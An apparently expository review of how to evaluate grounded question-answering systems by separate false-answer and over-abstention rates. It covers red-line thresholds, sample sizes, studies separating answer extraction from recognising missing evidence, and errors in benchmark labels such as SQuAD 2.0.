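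The usual correction is to divide the allowed chance of error by the number of attempts. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* does this when it tries many thresholds on one set of examples. For ten attempts, each version would need a 99.5% bound, and showing a rate below 1% would take 528 questions without an error instead of 299. Testing once takes fewer questions. Ren and colleagues tuned LatWeave on 1,171 IIRC questions and tested it once on the other 130. Wagner also warns that the limit must be set before testing, since picking whichever limit a system happened to meet voids the guarantee.

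### A separate sample size for evidence-absent questions

A large test can still leave the false-answer rate uncertain if few of its questions lack evidence. In the invented test, 200 of the 1,000 questions lack evidence, so even a result with no false answers would only show that the rate is below 1.5%. If 5% of questions lacked evidence, 1,000 would include only 50 such cases, and the bound would be 5.8%. Collecting 299 evidence-absent questions from real traffic at that share would take about 6,000 questions, so setting the size of that group separately requires far fewer questions.

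LatWeave gave a false answer to one of the only 35 unanswerable questions in its test. The observed false-answer rate is 2.9%, but the upper bound is about 13%, so its true honesty rate could be well below the measured 97.1%.

### Arbitrary limits, tuning and near misses

Choosing a cap of 1% over 2% is somewhat arbitrary, but the penalties in a composite score are no less so, and a cap is easier to relate to consequences. If a hospital's assistant gets 10,000 questions a month and 5% lack evidence, a 1% cap allows an average of at most five fabricated answers a month. A hospital board can discuss that more easily than a penalty of 9 points. If the share of questions without evidence rose to 20%, the same cap would allow 20 fabricated answers a month, so the board would need to revisit the cap when the mix of questions changed.

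With one limit for all questions, a made-up acronym also counts as much as a made-up dose. Separate limits for different kinds of question would help, but each kind would then need its own sample.

Developers may also tune their systems to any fixed gate. The two-limit rule blocks the crudest method, blanket caution, because caution lowers competence, but a developer can still set the threshold on familiar questions and fail on new ones. *Signed but Steerable* compared signals for deciding when to abstain and found that their ranking reversed from one dataset to another. The best signal on SQuAD had an AUROC of 0.86 there but came last on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, with 0.70. Hidden questions from the intended use are the best protection, although someone has to keep writing new ones.

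The objection about near misses seems to me the most serious in practice. Under a 1% cap, lowering the true rate from 1.1% to 0.9% turns a fail into a pass, but lowering it further to 0.1% doesn't change the result. In Ma and colleagues' test of five models, the best criticized a paper without grounds in 21.7% of cases and the worst in 87.8%. A 20% cap would fail all five and treat the best and worst the same. A few grading mistakes can also change the result for a model close to the cap.

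Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by publishing the rates and bounds with the verdict, and by using the limits only to screen systems before comparing the rest. They can also send versions close to a limit to a human reviewer, as in the tool that Zeloni and colleagues describe. Testers can also collect more questions, but they have to plan for this in advance, because extending a test only after a narrow failure amounts to a second attempt.

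A failure may also be due more to the test than to the system. Wagner repeated his whole procedure on 100 random divisions of the questions for each model. The smallest model passed 18 times and the 8-billion-parameter Llama passed 68 times. Whenever a model passed, it also stayed under the cap for unanswerable questions on the final test, so passes were reliable, but many failures probably came from having too few questions.

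### Published release criteria

No public release document from 2025 or 2026 seems to set numeric limits on both rates for grounded question answering. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra reports factual errors on conversations where users had flagged mistakes and compares the model with its predecessor, but its section on hallucinations gives no pass mark. The card does apply a threshold to cyber capability, where reaching the "Critical" level triggers stronger safeguards.

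GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, is a closer case because it answers only from published guidance. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, including groundedness, factual accuracy and answer rate. Each change had to aim to improve at least one without compromising the others. This rule resembles a set of red lines, but it compares each version with the last and sets no numerical thresholds. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, but these figures are results rather than limits. The British government's testing guidance, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, makes senior officials and governance boards responsible for go/no-go decisions based on evidence.

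Private limits may be more common. Zeloni and colleagues' tool stores each client's thresholds and records which version applied to each decision, but the clients' data and results are confidential.

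## Whether answering and abstaining are separate abilities

Two rates are most informative if finding an answer in a passage and noticing that the passage lacks one are different skills, so that a model can be good at one and bad at the other. If competence and honesty always rose together, as they might if both came from careful reading, one rate would predict the other and an evaluator could skip the second sample. If raising one rate always lowered the other, red lines on both would select a range of threshold settings, not a better model.

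### Similar scores, different false-answer rates

The most direct evidence comes from *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026), which tested 13 models on RadQA, a set of questions about hospital radiology reports. Physicians wrote the questions from the referral for the scan, without seeing the report, so some questions have no answer in the report even though they weren't designed to be unanswerable. The test has 614 questions about 104 reports, and 154 of the questions are evidence-absent. For each question, a model must copy out the shortest stretch of the report that answers it or mark it unanswerable.

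RadQA is usually scored by pooled F1, as SQuAD 2.0 is, so a justified abstention scores 1 and a wrong decision about whether to answer scores 0. With no examples in the prompt, 11 of the 13 models had F1 scores between 0.669 and 0.738, but their false-answer rates ranged from 11.7% to 26.0%.

Three of those models show what F1 hides. The last column follows from the other three.

| Model | F1, all questions | False-answer rate | Over-abstention rate | F1 on the evidence-present questions it answered |
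|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.717 | 11.7% | 12.8% | 0.76 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.710 | 22.7% | 6.1% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.676 | 26.0% | 13.0% | 0.75 |

Maverick gave 35 false answers and Sonnet 4.5 gave 18. The 17 extra false answers lowered Maverick's F1 by only 0.028, and it made up most of that by declining 31 fewer evidence-present questions. By the equal-variance formulas, *d′* is about 2.3 for both models, so Maverick seems to tell the two kinds of question apart about as well as Sonnet 4.5 but to have a lower answering threshold.

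DeepSeek V3.2 declined 60 evidence-present questions, one more than Sonnet 4.5, and was about as accurate on those it answered. Yet it answered 40 of the evidence-absent questions. A lower threshold for answering can't explain that, because it would also have reduced the needless abstentions. DeepSeek seems about as good as Sonnet 4.5 at finding answers in these reports but worse at detecting when the answer is missing (its *d′* is about 1.8). The difference in false answers between the two models was significant on both of Sinha and McDonald's tests.

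Across all 13 models, those with higher F1 tended to give fewer false answers (correlation −0.59). But part of that correlation is automatic, because F1 includes credit for justified abstentions. When Sinha and McDonald used F1 on the evidence-present questions alone, the correlation shrank to −0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 13 models.

They also tested whether false answers came from poor reading within each model. If so, a model should give more false answers on the reports where it extracts answers badly. They found no such pattern on the 52 reports with both kinds of question. But with only about four evidence-present questions per report, their measure of reading was noisy, so they could have missed a modest link.

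### Splitting a change in F1

Sinha and McDonald also tested how changing the prompt affects each model, which comparisons between models can't show. They ran every model under four conditions, starting with no worked examples and then adding one at a time: a question answered in the report's Findings section, one answered in its Impression section (the radiologist's conclusions), and one the report doesn't answer.

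To see what each example affected, they split the change in F1 into two terms. Let *d* be the change in a question's score from one prompt to the next, and *n* the number of questions in the whole test. Let *E* be the set of evidence-present questions that the model answered under both prompts. F1 is an average over all *n* questions, so its change is the average of *d*, and every question is either in *E* or outside it:

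change in F1 = (sum of *d* inside *E*) ÷ *n* + (sum of *d* outside *E*) ÷ *n*

The model answered both times inside *E*, so a score there can change only if the model copied different words. Sinha and McDonald call this part the extraction term. Outside *E*, a score can change only if the model switched between answering and abstaining. They call this part the answerability shift.

Here is an invented test of five questions.

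| Question | First prompt | Second prompt | Change | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence present | Answers, 0.6 | Answers, 0.8 | +0.2 | Extraction |
| Evidence present | Answers, 0.9 | Answers, 0.8 | −0.1 | Extraction |
| Evidence present | Answers, 0.7 | Abstains, 0 | −0.7 | Answerability |
| Evidence present | Abstains, 0 | Abstains, 0 | 0 | Answerability |
| Evidence absent | Answers, 0 | Abstains, 1 | +1.0 | Answerability |

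F1 rises from 0.44 to 0.52. Of that 0.08 gain, the extraction term contributes 0.1 ÷ 5 = 0.02 and the answerability shift contributes 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.06. Average F1 on the four evidence-present questions falls from 0.55 to 0.40 because the model newly abstained on one of them, even though its answers improved slightly on the questions it answered both times.

If a model starts to answer a question because it has found a sentence it previously overlooked, its reading has improved, but the split counts that gain in the answerability shift. The extraction term still measures only reading, on a fixed set of questions.

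### What one unanswerable example did

Adding the unanswerable example lowered average F1 by 0.0126. The answerability shift contributed −0.0127 to this change and the extraction term contributed +0.0001, so the example had almost no effect on how well the models copied out answers. Extraction did not change significantly in any of the 13 models.

Summed over all the models, the drop is about 101 points, where one point is a fully correct response. The models withdrew 272 answers to evidence-present questions. Those answers had averaged 0.701 points, so withdrawing them lost about 191 points. The models also withdrew 73 false answers and gave 18 new ones, for a net gain of 55 points. They gained about 35 more points by answering about 50 evidence-present questions that they hadn't answered before.

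Sinha and McDonald tested whether the new abstentions selectively removed poor answers by comparing the earlier scores of the 272 withdrawn answers with those of the answers the models kept. The withdrawn answers had averaged 0.701 and the kept answers 0.745. Selective abstention should have produced a much larger gap, and after adjusting for differences between models, this one could have been chance. Of the withdrawn answers, 76% had scored at least 0.5, so the models lost about 207 reasonable answers for a net reduction of 55 false ones.

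The test can detect selectivity where it exists. When Ministral 3 14B, the weakest model, received the two answerable examples, it declined 22 questions it had previously answered. It had averaged 0.083 on those questions, compared with 0.676 on the ones it kept answering.

The new abstentions fell disproportionately on false answers. Without the unanswerable example, the models gave about 342 false answers and 5,351 answers to evidence-present questions. With it, they withdrew 21% of the false answers and 5% of the others. They were therefore about four times as likely to withdraw an answer if the evidence was absent, but most of the withdrawn answers were still to evidence-present questions, because the models had answered so many more of those. A higher answering threshold would have the same effect.

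LLaMA 4 Scout shows this most clearly, and it accounts for 34 of the net 55 fewer false answers.

| Examples in Scout's prompt | F1 | False-answer rate | Over-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.672 | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| One answerable | 0.660 | 40.3% | 5.4% |
| Two answerable | 0.682 | 34.4% | 4.8% |
| Two answerable, one unanswerable | 0.662 | 12.3% | 18.5% |

The last example cut Scout's false-answer rate by almost two-thirds. The criterion moved from −0.6 to 0.1 but *d′* stayed at 2.1, so Scout abstained more often without getting better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Across all four prompts, its false-answer rate varied by 28 points and its F1 by only 0.022.

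Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, produced a similar pattern by adding a fixed vector to a small model's internal activations. The model then abstained more often, both when abstaining was correct and when it could have answered.

Scout may be unusually sensitive to the unanswerable example. Over-abstention rose in 12 of the 13 models, but the false-answer rate fell in only seven, so several models over-abstained more without giving fewer false answers. Sinha and McDonald used only one unanswerable example, which asked about gallbladder stones in a report that described a stone in the bile duct. A more clearly unanswerable question might have had a different effect. Since the example always came third, the design can't separate the effect of an unanswerable example from the effect of adding any third example.

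The two answerable examples are harder to interpret because the result depends on the measure. Together they raised F1 by 0.0136, and 64% of the gain was answerability shift. When Sinha and McDonald scored the same answers with RadGraph F1, which counts matching clinical findings and the relations between them instead of matching words, the gain was 0.0235 and 73% of it was extraction. They had no radiologists to judge the answers, so they don't say which measure is more accurate. For the unanswerable example, nearly all the change was answerability shift on both measures.

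### A vote on whether to answer

If deciding whether to answer is a separate skill, it should be possible to improve that decision without changing extraction. Sinha and McDonald tried this with a consensus gate. The gate keeps a model's answer if at least *t* of the other 12 models also answered the question, even if their answers differed, and otherwise replaces it with an abstention. It never edits an answer or replaces an abstention with an answer. They chose *t* using half of the reports, measured the effect on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits.

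With no examples in the prompt, the gate lowered the average false-answer rate by 4.0 points and raised over-abstention by 1.0 point, with no detectable change in F1. DeepSeek V3.2's false-answer rate fell the most, by 14.4 points.

The gate gave a much better tradeoff than the unanswerable example. Compared with the prompt with two answerable examples, the gate would remove about five false answers per model over the whole test and lose about four answers to evidence-present questions. The unanswerable example removed about four false answers and lost about 17 answers to evidence-present questions. The gate therefore improved the decision about whether to answer, probably because the other models' choices carry information about whether the report contains an answer.

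Voting this way takes a lot of compute, since every question needs 13 model calls. The same 13 models also supplied both the votes and the results. The result shows that a system's honesty rate can rise with little loss of competence and without any change in how its models read, but it doesn't show that any one model has the skill.

### Whether larger models abstain better

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, conclude that a model's ability to refuse when the context is flawed scales independently of its ability to answer. They started with questions that leading models had answered correctly, then used language models to introduce a flaw into the question or its context, such as a missing fact, a contradiction or an ambiguous name. A mild flaw should leave the question answerable, but if the flaw is more serious, the model being tested should decline and give a code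 for the reason.

Increasing model size did not improve answering and refusal together in either the Qwen 1.5 or the Llama 3.1 family. In Qwen 1.5, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 13.0% with 4 billion parameters to 56.1% with 7 billion, while refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size. In Llama 3.1, refusal accuracy roughly tripled from the 8-billion to the 70-billion model, while answer accuracy fell slightly.

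That is weaker evidence for separate abilities than it looks, because refusal accuracy counts a refusal as correct only if the model also gives the right reason code. In the single-passage version, GPT-4o declined 95.7% of the questions it should have declined, but its refusal accuracy was only 51.8%. A small model could have a reasonable honesty rate and still score badly because it mixes up the codes. A higher threshold for answering would also produce Llama's pattern of more correct refusals and slightly fewer correct answers.

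The nine leading models in the study, from 2024 and 2025, differed widely in threshold. GPT-4o declined 62.8% of the questions it should have answered, while o4-mini declined 17.8%. But o4-mini answered 21.5% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 4.3% for GPT-4o. Muhamed and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between the two kinds of error and describe it as a trade-off that models can't escape. By the equal-variance formulas, *d′* is between 1.4 and 1.7 for all nine, a narrow range for models whose over-abstention rates differ by as much as 45 points.

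The version with ten passages per question better supports the idea that answering well and knowing when to abstain are separate abilities. When the nine models answered a question they should have answered, the relevant passages fully supported between 83% and 96% of their answers. Yet the models could hardly tell which questions to answer, with *d′* between 0.3 and 0.7. GPT-4o declined 94.0% of the questions it should have declined and 89.1% of those it should have answered. Muhamed and colleagues had chosen questions that leading models could answer perfectly before the rewriting, so we would expect well-supported answers. Even so, the results show that models can have trouble judging whether to answer questions that are easy to answer.

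The OLMo-2 models were also used to compare two training methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample responses, and direct preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Direct preference optimization raised answer accuracy by 10.2 points and refusal accuracy by 2.8 on average, but not every model improved on both. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 11.6 points on refusal and lost 4.0 on answering, while the smallest model gained 10.4 on answering and lost 4.0 on refusal. The two largest models improved on both measures.

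### Training for both duties

Training a model both to answer and to abstain is a stronger test, since it might improve the model's judgment as well as move its threshold for answering. Zhao and colleagues trained two small models with rewards. A response earns 0.5 for the right format and another 1 for correctly labeling the evidence sufficient or insufficient. It can earn more for quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer, but only if the evidence is sufficient and the response labels it that way. A wrong label ends the scoring, so a lucky guess on a question without sufficient evidence earns nothing extra.

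They also removed the evidence from half of the training questions by replacing the supporting passages with distractors. The distractors came from several retrievers, so some were near misses and others were obviously irrelevant. Another language model judged the responses. The percentages below show how often the responses were correct when the evidence was present and how often they were abstentions when it was absent.

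| Model and test | Evidence present: before → after | Evidence absent: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% → 91.6% | 60.8% → 66.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 78.8% → 74.3% | 42.2% → 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% → 88.9% | 89.2% → 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 70.6% → 70.1% | 30.7% → 74.5% |

Both rates rose only for Qwen on HotpotQA, by six questions out of 296 and 11 out of 204. Those gains could easily be chance, since there was only one training run. On QASPER, Qwen lost 55 correct answers and gained 82 justified abstentions. Llama on HotpotQA gained 182 correct answers and lost 91 justified abstentions.

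On QASPER, Llama gained 110 justified abstentions and lost only six correct answers, which a higher threshold for answering would be unlikely to achieve by itself. Llama may have become better at noticing missing evidence. It may also have declined more questions that had evidence, but offset the loss by answering the rest more accurately. This could happen because the competence rate is the share of these questions answered multiplied by extraction accuracy. Zhao and colleagues don't report over-abstention separately for this comparison, so both explanations remain possible.

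The comparison also mixes training with a change of prompt. The untrained models' prompts included three worked examples, one of them unanswerable, while the trained models' prompts included none. The RadQA results make that difference hard to dismiss. The gain may also be specific to the training data. A model that Zhao and colleagues trained on a different dataset scored 90.9% and 59.3% on HotpotQA, about the same as the untrained Qwen3-4B.

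Training that rewards only answering or only abstaining tends to damage the other ability. Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with ARENA, an earlier method whose rewards don't account for missing evidence. On HotpotQA, the model answered 90.5% of questions correctly when the evidence was present but abstained on only 38.7% when it was absent. When trained with TrustAlign, a method that teaches models to refuse, the same model abstained on 96.6% of the questions without evidence but correctly answered only 11.5% of those with it.

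Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, train on the exact point where the evidence becomes sufficient. Their questions need two or more facts from different passages. For each of 2,400 questions, they build four contexts: one with no real support, one with part of the support, one with just enough, and one with enough plus extra material. The model should abstain on the first two and answer on the last two.

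Their method, Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training, gives each context a score *s*, the log-probability of starting the answer minus the log-probability of abstaining. The model leans toward answering when *s* is positive. One part of the training penalty applies to the partial context, with score *s*₁, and the barely sufficient one, with score *s*₂:

penalty = max(0, *s*₁ + *m*) + max(0, *m* − *s*₂)

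The penalty is zero only when *s*₁ is at or below −*m* and *s*₂ is at or above *m*. A model that only became more cautious would lower both scores, which reduces the first part of the penalty but raises the second. To bring both parts to zero, the model has to respond to whether the fact is missing.

They compared this with three other ways of training the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same questions.

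| Training | F1, evidence present | Over-abstention rate | Unsupported answers, evidence absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient contexts only | 0.660 | 0% | 77.8% |
| Boundary training | 0.584 | 23.4% | 9.5% |
| A special token for abstaining | 0.590 | 23.6% | 10.1% |
| "Sure" and "unsure" labels | 0.544 | 24.7% | 16.3% |

Compared with training on sufficient contexts only, boundary training increased honesty but reduced competence. Competence fell less than the over-abstention rate suggests. If the model had declined 23.4% of the questions at random, F1 should have fallen by about 0.154, but it fell by only 0.076. Either the model mostly declined questions it would have answered badly, or it answered the others better.

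Boundary training did better than the "sure" and "unsure" labels on all three measures, so a moved threshold alone doesn't explain the difference. But it had almost no advantage over the special token. It switched from abstaining to answering at the right context for 80.7% of questions, against 78.1% for the special token, and its F1 was slightly lower. Sato and colleagues ran each method once and report no scores for the untrained model, so their results don't show whether training raised both rates.

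### Three things that can change

These results make more sense if we distinguish three things: the ability to extract an answer from the evidence, the ability to notice that evidence is missing, and the threshold for acting on that. "Abstaining" covers the last two. The threshold is clearly separate from extraction, because one example in a prompt changed the threshold and left extraction unchanged.

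Reasonable evidence suggests that noticing when evidence is missing is also separate from reading. DeepSeek V3.2 matched Sonnet 4.5 at extraction but did much worse on false answers, and the vote among models improved the decision to answer without changing the answers. I'm less sure that training can improve noticing in a single model without affecting its other abilities. Llama's result on QASPER suggests it can, but an experiment would need to use the same prompt before and after training, and report over-abstention and extraction on a fixed set of questions.

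The source of an improvement matters to a buyer with red lines, because a gain that comes from the prompt could be undone by the next person to edit it. With two answerable examples in its prompt, Scout has an honesty rate of 65.6% and fails a red line of 85%. Adding the unanswerable example raises the rate to 87.7%, which passes, though Scout is no better at recognizing missing evidence. That may be all the buyer needs, provided the competence rate still meets its own limit.

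## How to establish that the evidence is absent

Every rate so far is accurate only if the evaluator put each question in the right group. If a passage contains the answer to a question labeled evidence-absent, a system that finds the answer loses a point on honesty and gets no credit toward its competence rate. If a passage lacks the answer to a question labeled evidence-present, a system that rightly abstains looks overcautious.

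Wrong labels distort the results of good systems most. Suppose that a share *ε* of the evidence-absent questions actually have evidence. If a system's real false-answer rate is *F*, and it answers a share *H* of the questions that have evidence, the test will show:

measured false-answer rate = (1 − *ε*) × *F* + *ε* × *H*

If 7% of the questions labeled as lacking evidence actually have it, System A's measured false-answer rate of 40% corresponds to a real rate of about 36%, which hardly matters. System B's measured rate of 10% corresponds to a real rate of 4.9%, so about half of its apparent false answers would be answers to questions that have evidence. A perfect reader would have a measured rate of 7% and fail a cap of 5%.

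### Absent from the context or from the collection

The paragraph about the Endangered Species Act doesn't name the 1937 treaty, but another Wikipedia article may well name it. If it does, the answer is absent from the context but present in the collection. The same thing happens whenever a retriever misses the passage a question needs. The question's label then depends on whether the evaluator means absent from the context or absent from the collection.

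Suppose the labels in the invented test described the collection, so that 800 questions had an answer somewhere in it. Suppose also that the retriever missed the needed passage for 72 of them, matching the 9% miss rate found in DeclineCraft, and that System B abstained on 65 of these and answered the other 7 wrongly.

| System B | Labels describe the collection | Labels describe the context |
|---|---|---|
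| Evidence-present questions | 800 | 728 |
| Evidence-absent questions | 200 | 272 |
| Competence rate | 580/800 = 72.5% | 580/728 = 79.7% |
| Over-abstention rate | 180/800 = 22.5% | 115/728 = 15.8% |
| Honesty rate | 180/200 = 90% | 245/272 = 90.1% |

The responses are the same in both columns, but the competence rate differs by 7 points. Context labels are right for judging the language model, which can't answer from a passage it never received. Collection labels are right for judging the whole product, because a user who is wrongly told that the documents don't cover a question is badly served, whichever component failed. An evaluator who wants both figures also needs the retriever's recall. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out that recall measures whether the evidence is available before the model reads anything.

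A semantic search always returns its best few passages, even if its index doesn't contain the answer, so the retriever doesn't signal when evidence is absent. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it doesn't hold a page. When Chen, Hua and Xiao told 12 small and mid-sized models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions that lacked sufficient evidence.

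Absence from a collection is harder to establish than absence from a passage, because nobody can read the whole collection for every question. Peng and colleagues use a program that extracts key phrases from the collection, finds recent news articles on the same subjects, and has a language model write questions from those articles. The program then retrieves the passages in the collection that best match each question and discards the question if any of them contains the answer. Like the systems it tests, this procedure can miss an answer because the retriever doesn't find the passage containing it. DeclineCraft asks about features that appeared after the collection's cut-off date, which is safer but works only for collections with a clear date and subjects that change.

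### Sufficient context

Labeling a context also requires a rule for what counts as support. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. "Plausible" means that it could answer the question, so a question about a birthplace needs a location.

In their examples, a passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient for a question about where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to name the country, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Inconclusive or contradictory contexts count as insufficient.

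The rule doesn't require a reference answer, so an evaluator can apply it to real traffic, where nobody has written one. Under this rule, a context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false.

Joren and colleagues labeled 115 difficult cases by hand and tested automatic raters on them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93.0% of the labels. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly range from about 87% to 96%. Without the worked example, the match rate fell to 87.0%. Checking only whether the reference answer appears in the context matched 80.9% of the labels.

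The reported precision and recall imply that 62 of the 115 contexts were sufficient and 53 were not, and that Gemini misclassified four contexts in each group. The string check missed 15 of the 62 sufficient contexts, so the absence of the expected words is weak evidence that the answer is absent.

Even 93% accuracy can be too low to measure an honesty rate. If an evaluator used a rater with Gemini's error rates to sort 800 questions with evidence and 200 without, the rater would put about 52 questions with evidence in the evidence-absent group and about 15 without evidence in the evidence-present group. The evidence-absent group would then have about 237 questions, 22% of them with evidence, so a perfect system would appear to have a false-answer rate of 22%. Joren and colleagues chose hard cases, so the error rate on ordinary questions may be lower. But the problem gets worse as evidence-absent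 questions become rarer.

The same rater's results suggest that the evidence-present labels need checking too. Joren and colleagues applied the rater to questions from the answerable part of MuSiQue, a test that requires combining up to four facts, and it rated 55.4% of the contexts insufficient. Some of those ratings are probably wrong, because long chains of facts are hard for a rater to follow. But if even a tenth of the contexts lack the answer, a system that abstains properly can't score above 90% on competence.

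### SAGE-QA and the labels in SQuAD 2.0

Strong models' answers now differ from the labels in SQuAD 2.0 often enough to affect comparisons between the models. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) gave several models 10,000 questions from the dataset's public validation set, 4,990 labeled answerable and 5,010 labeled unanswerable. The prompts for the two leading models contained no worked examples.

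| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: exact match with a reference answer | 3,937 | 4,220 |
| Answerable: any other answer | 888 | 599 |
| Answerable: abstention | 165 | 171 |
| Unanswerable: abstention | 4,584 | 4,446 |
| Unanswerable: answer | 426 (8.5%) | 564 (11.3%) |

On these figures, Gemini is more competent than Claude, with 283 more exact matches on answerable questions, but less honest, because it answered 138 more of the unanswerable ones. Its net lead of 145 gives it a pooled score of 86.66%, compared with 85.21% for Claude.

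Sekharan and colleagues then had another model, GPT-6 Luna, review every answer that failed. They gave this judge the passage, the question and the answer, but not the reference answers or the label. It scored each answer on how fully the passage supported it and how completely it answered the question, and they counted a score of at least 0.95 out of 1 as acceptance. The judge accepted 385 of Claude's 426 answers to "unanswerable" questions (90.4%) and 517 of Gemini's 564 (91.7%).

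If the judge was right every time, the false-answer rates fall to 0.9% for Claude and 1.0% for Gemini, and the gap between them nearly disappears. The models also tie on answerable questions, with exactly 4,783 correct answers each, because the judge accepted most of the answers that hadn't matched a reference. Many of those answers were presumably paraphrases. Sekharan and colleagues give the example of a reply about "finding a round trip of at most 10 km" through Milan, which scores zero because the reference answers word it differently.

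This doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. The judge is a language model, and the same decoys that mislead the models it reviews may mislead it too. Nobody checked its verdicts by hand, and Sekharan and colleagues treat the accepted answers as cases to examine, not as confirmed labeling errors. The review covered only failures, so it could only raise scores, and an abstention on a mislabeled question kept full credit.

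Rajpurkar and colleagues did, however, check 100 questions by hand and found a 7% error rate. At that rate, about 350 of the 5,010 questions would have wrong labels. The judge accepted Claude's answers to 385 questions and Gemini's to 517, so the count for Claude is close to that estimate and the count for Gemini is higher.

If 7% of the labels are wrong, the formula above gives a real false-answer rate of about 1.9% for Claude and about 4.8% for Gemini. But the 7% comes from a sample of 100, and its margin of error runs from about 3% to 14%, so Claude's real rate could be anywhere from zero to about 6%. Having people read the disputed passages, of which there are at most 902, would narrow this range a lot.

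Training on the benchmark also makes a low false-answer rate harder to interpret. Sekharan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 87,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0's training set, and its false-answer rate fell from 28.9% to 5.4%. If 7% of the labels are wrong, a model that judged every question correctly would still have a false-answer rate of 7%. A model could score lower only by declining some questions that the passage does answer, perhaps because it has learned how the question writers phrased their unanswerable questions. Chen, Hua and Xiao found that a classifier that saw only the questions could pick the answerable one of a pair 60.7% of the time on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the audit's margin of error is wide enough that a model could also reach 5.4% by judging the questions correctly.

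### How the construction affects difficulty

Even when the labels are correct, an honesty rate depends heavily on how the evaluator removed the evidence. For each of 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, Franzone and colleagues removed the supporting passage and all other passages on the same topic. They filled the context with ten other passages, chosen in five different ways, and gave each version to the same four models.

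| How they chose the other passages | Correct abstentions (of 400) |
|---|---|
| At random | 95.0% |
| GloVe, which uses older word vectors | 90.0% |
| Contriever, a semantic retriever | 76.8% |
| BM25, a keyword search | 74.0% |
| Nomic, a semantic retriever | 73.8% |

The honesty rate varied by 21 points, even though the questions and models were the same throughout. The random passages and most of those that GloVe found were obviously unrelated to the question. The other three retrievers returned near-miss passages, the kind a deployed system would normally get. A vendor that tested with random passages could therefore meet a red line of 90% with models that would fail it in use.

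Some of the drop might also come from wrong labels. A retriever that is good at finding near misses is also good at finding a passage elsewhere in the collection that answers the question. Franzone and colleagues removed whole topics to guard against this, but the rule a question needs could also appear under another heading. Evaluators who make the evidence-absent questions harder therefore need to have them checked more carefully.

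Rajpurkar and colleagues also found that scores depended on how the unanswerable questions were made. Their best model had an F1 score of 67.6 when crowdworkers wrote them, 83.0 when they came from other paragraphs of the same article, and 89.6 when a program made them by swapping names, numbers or antonyms into existing questions.

Test items that are easy to construct often contain cues that reveal the label without reading. Chen, Hua and Xiao measured how often a single cue was enough to identify which version in a pair had sufficient evidence. Guessing would be right half the time.

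| How the two versions differ | Cue | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated question replaces the original (SQuAD 2.0) | Words shared by question and passage | 99.3% |
| An unanswerable question written about the same passage replaces the original (SQuAD 2.0) | Words shared by question and passage | 57.3% |
| Another passage replaces a needed one (HotpotQA) | How well each passage covers the question's important words | 94.1% |
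| Each question comes with its own set of passages (IIRC) | Number of passages | 89.1% |
| A needed passage is missing from sets of very different sizes (NeoQA) | Number of passages | 56.3% |

A system could score well on some of these tests by abstaining whenever the context was short or shared few words with the question. Adding the same 20 passages to both versions on HotpotQA reduced the word-coverage cue to 51.0%. But a classifier that saw the passages without the question still succeeded 74.3% of the time, so other cues remained.

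### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

A passage can also support an answer that is false. Setiawan built a test called GRAB-RAG to compare this with missing evidence. It puts 1,000 questions from two datasets to three small models, with five passages each time, under these conditions:

- Supportive: all five places hold passages that support the answer.
- Degraded: three places hold supporting passages and two hold near-miss passages.
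- Missing: all five are near-miss passages.
- Misleading: one supporting passage has a wrong answer in place of the right one, and the other four are near misses.

For example, a passage that identified Tami Lynn as the singer of a song now names Anne Archer, and reads just as well. Setiawan could make a clean substitution for 532 of the questions, and used those to compare missing contexts with misleading ones.

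When explicitly told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of the questions whose evidence was missing, though the detailed results show no rate above 1.0%. When a passage supported a wrong answer, they answered 41.6% on average, with rates from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and dataset. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason first about whether the context was sufficient lowered the average only to 37.8%.

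Setiawan counts all of these answers as failures to abstain. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, however, the misleading context is sufficient, because it supports a plausible answer. If a model is told to answer only from the passages and names Anne Archer, it has arguably done what it was asked, since nothing in the passages shows that the name is wrong.

Questions with misleading evidence therefore need their own group and rate, rather than being combined with missing-evidence questions in one honesty rate. With the explicit prompt, the models abstained on 99.7% of the questions with missing evidence and 58.4% of those with misleading evidence. Averaging these to 79% would make it look as if the models often answer when evidence is missing, which they almost never did on this test.

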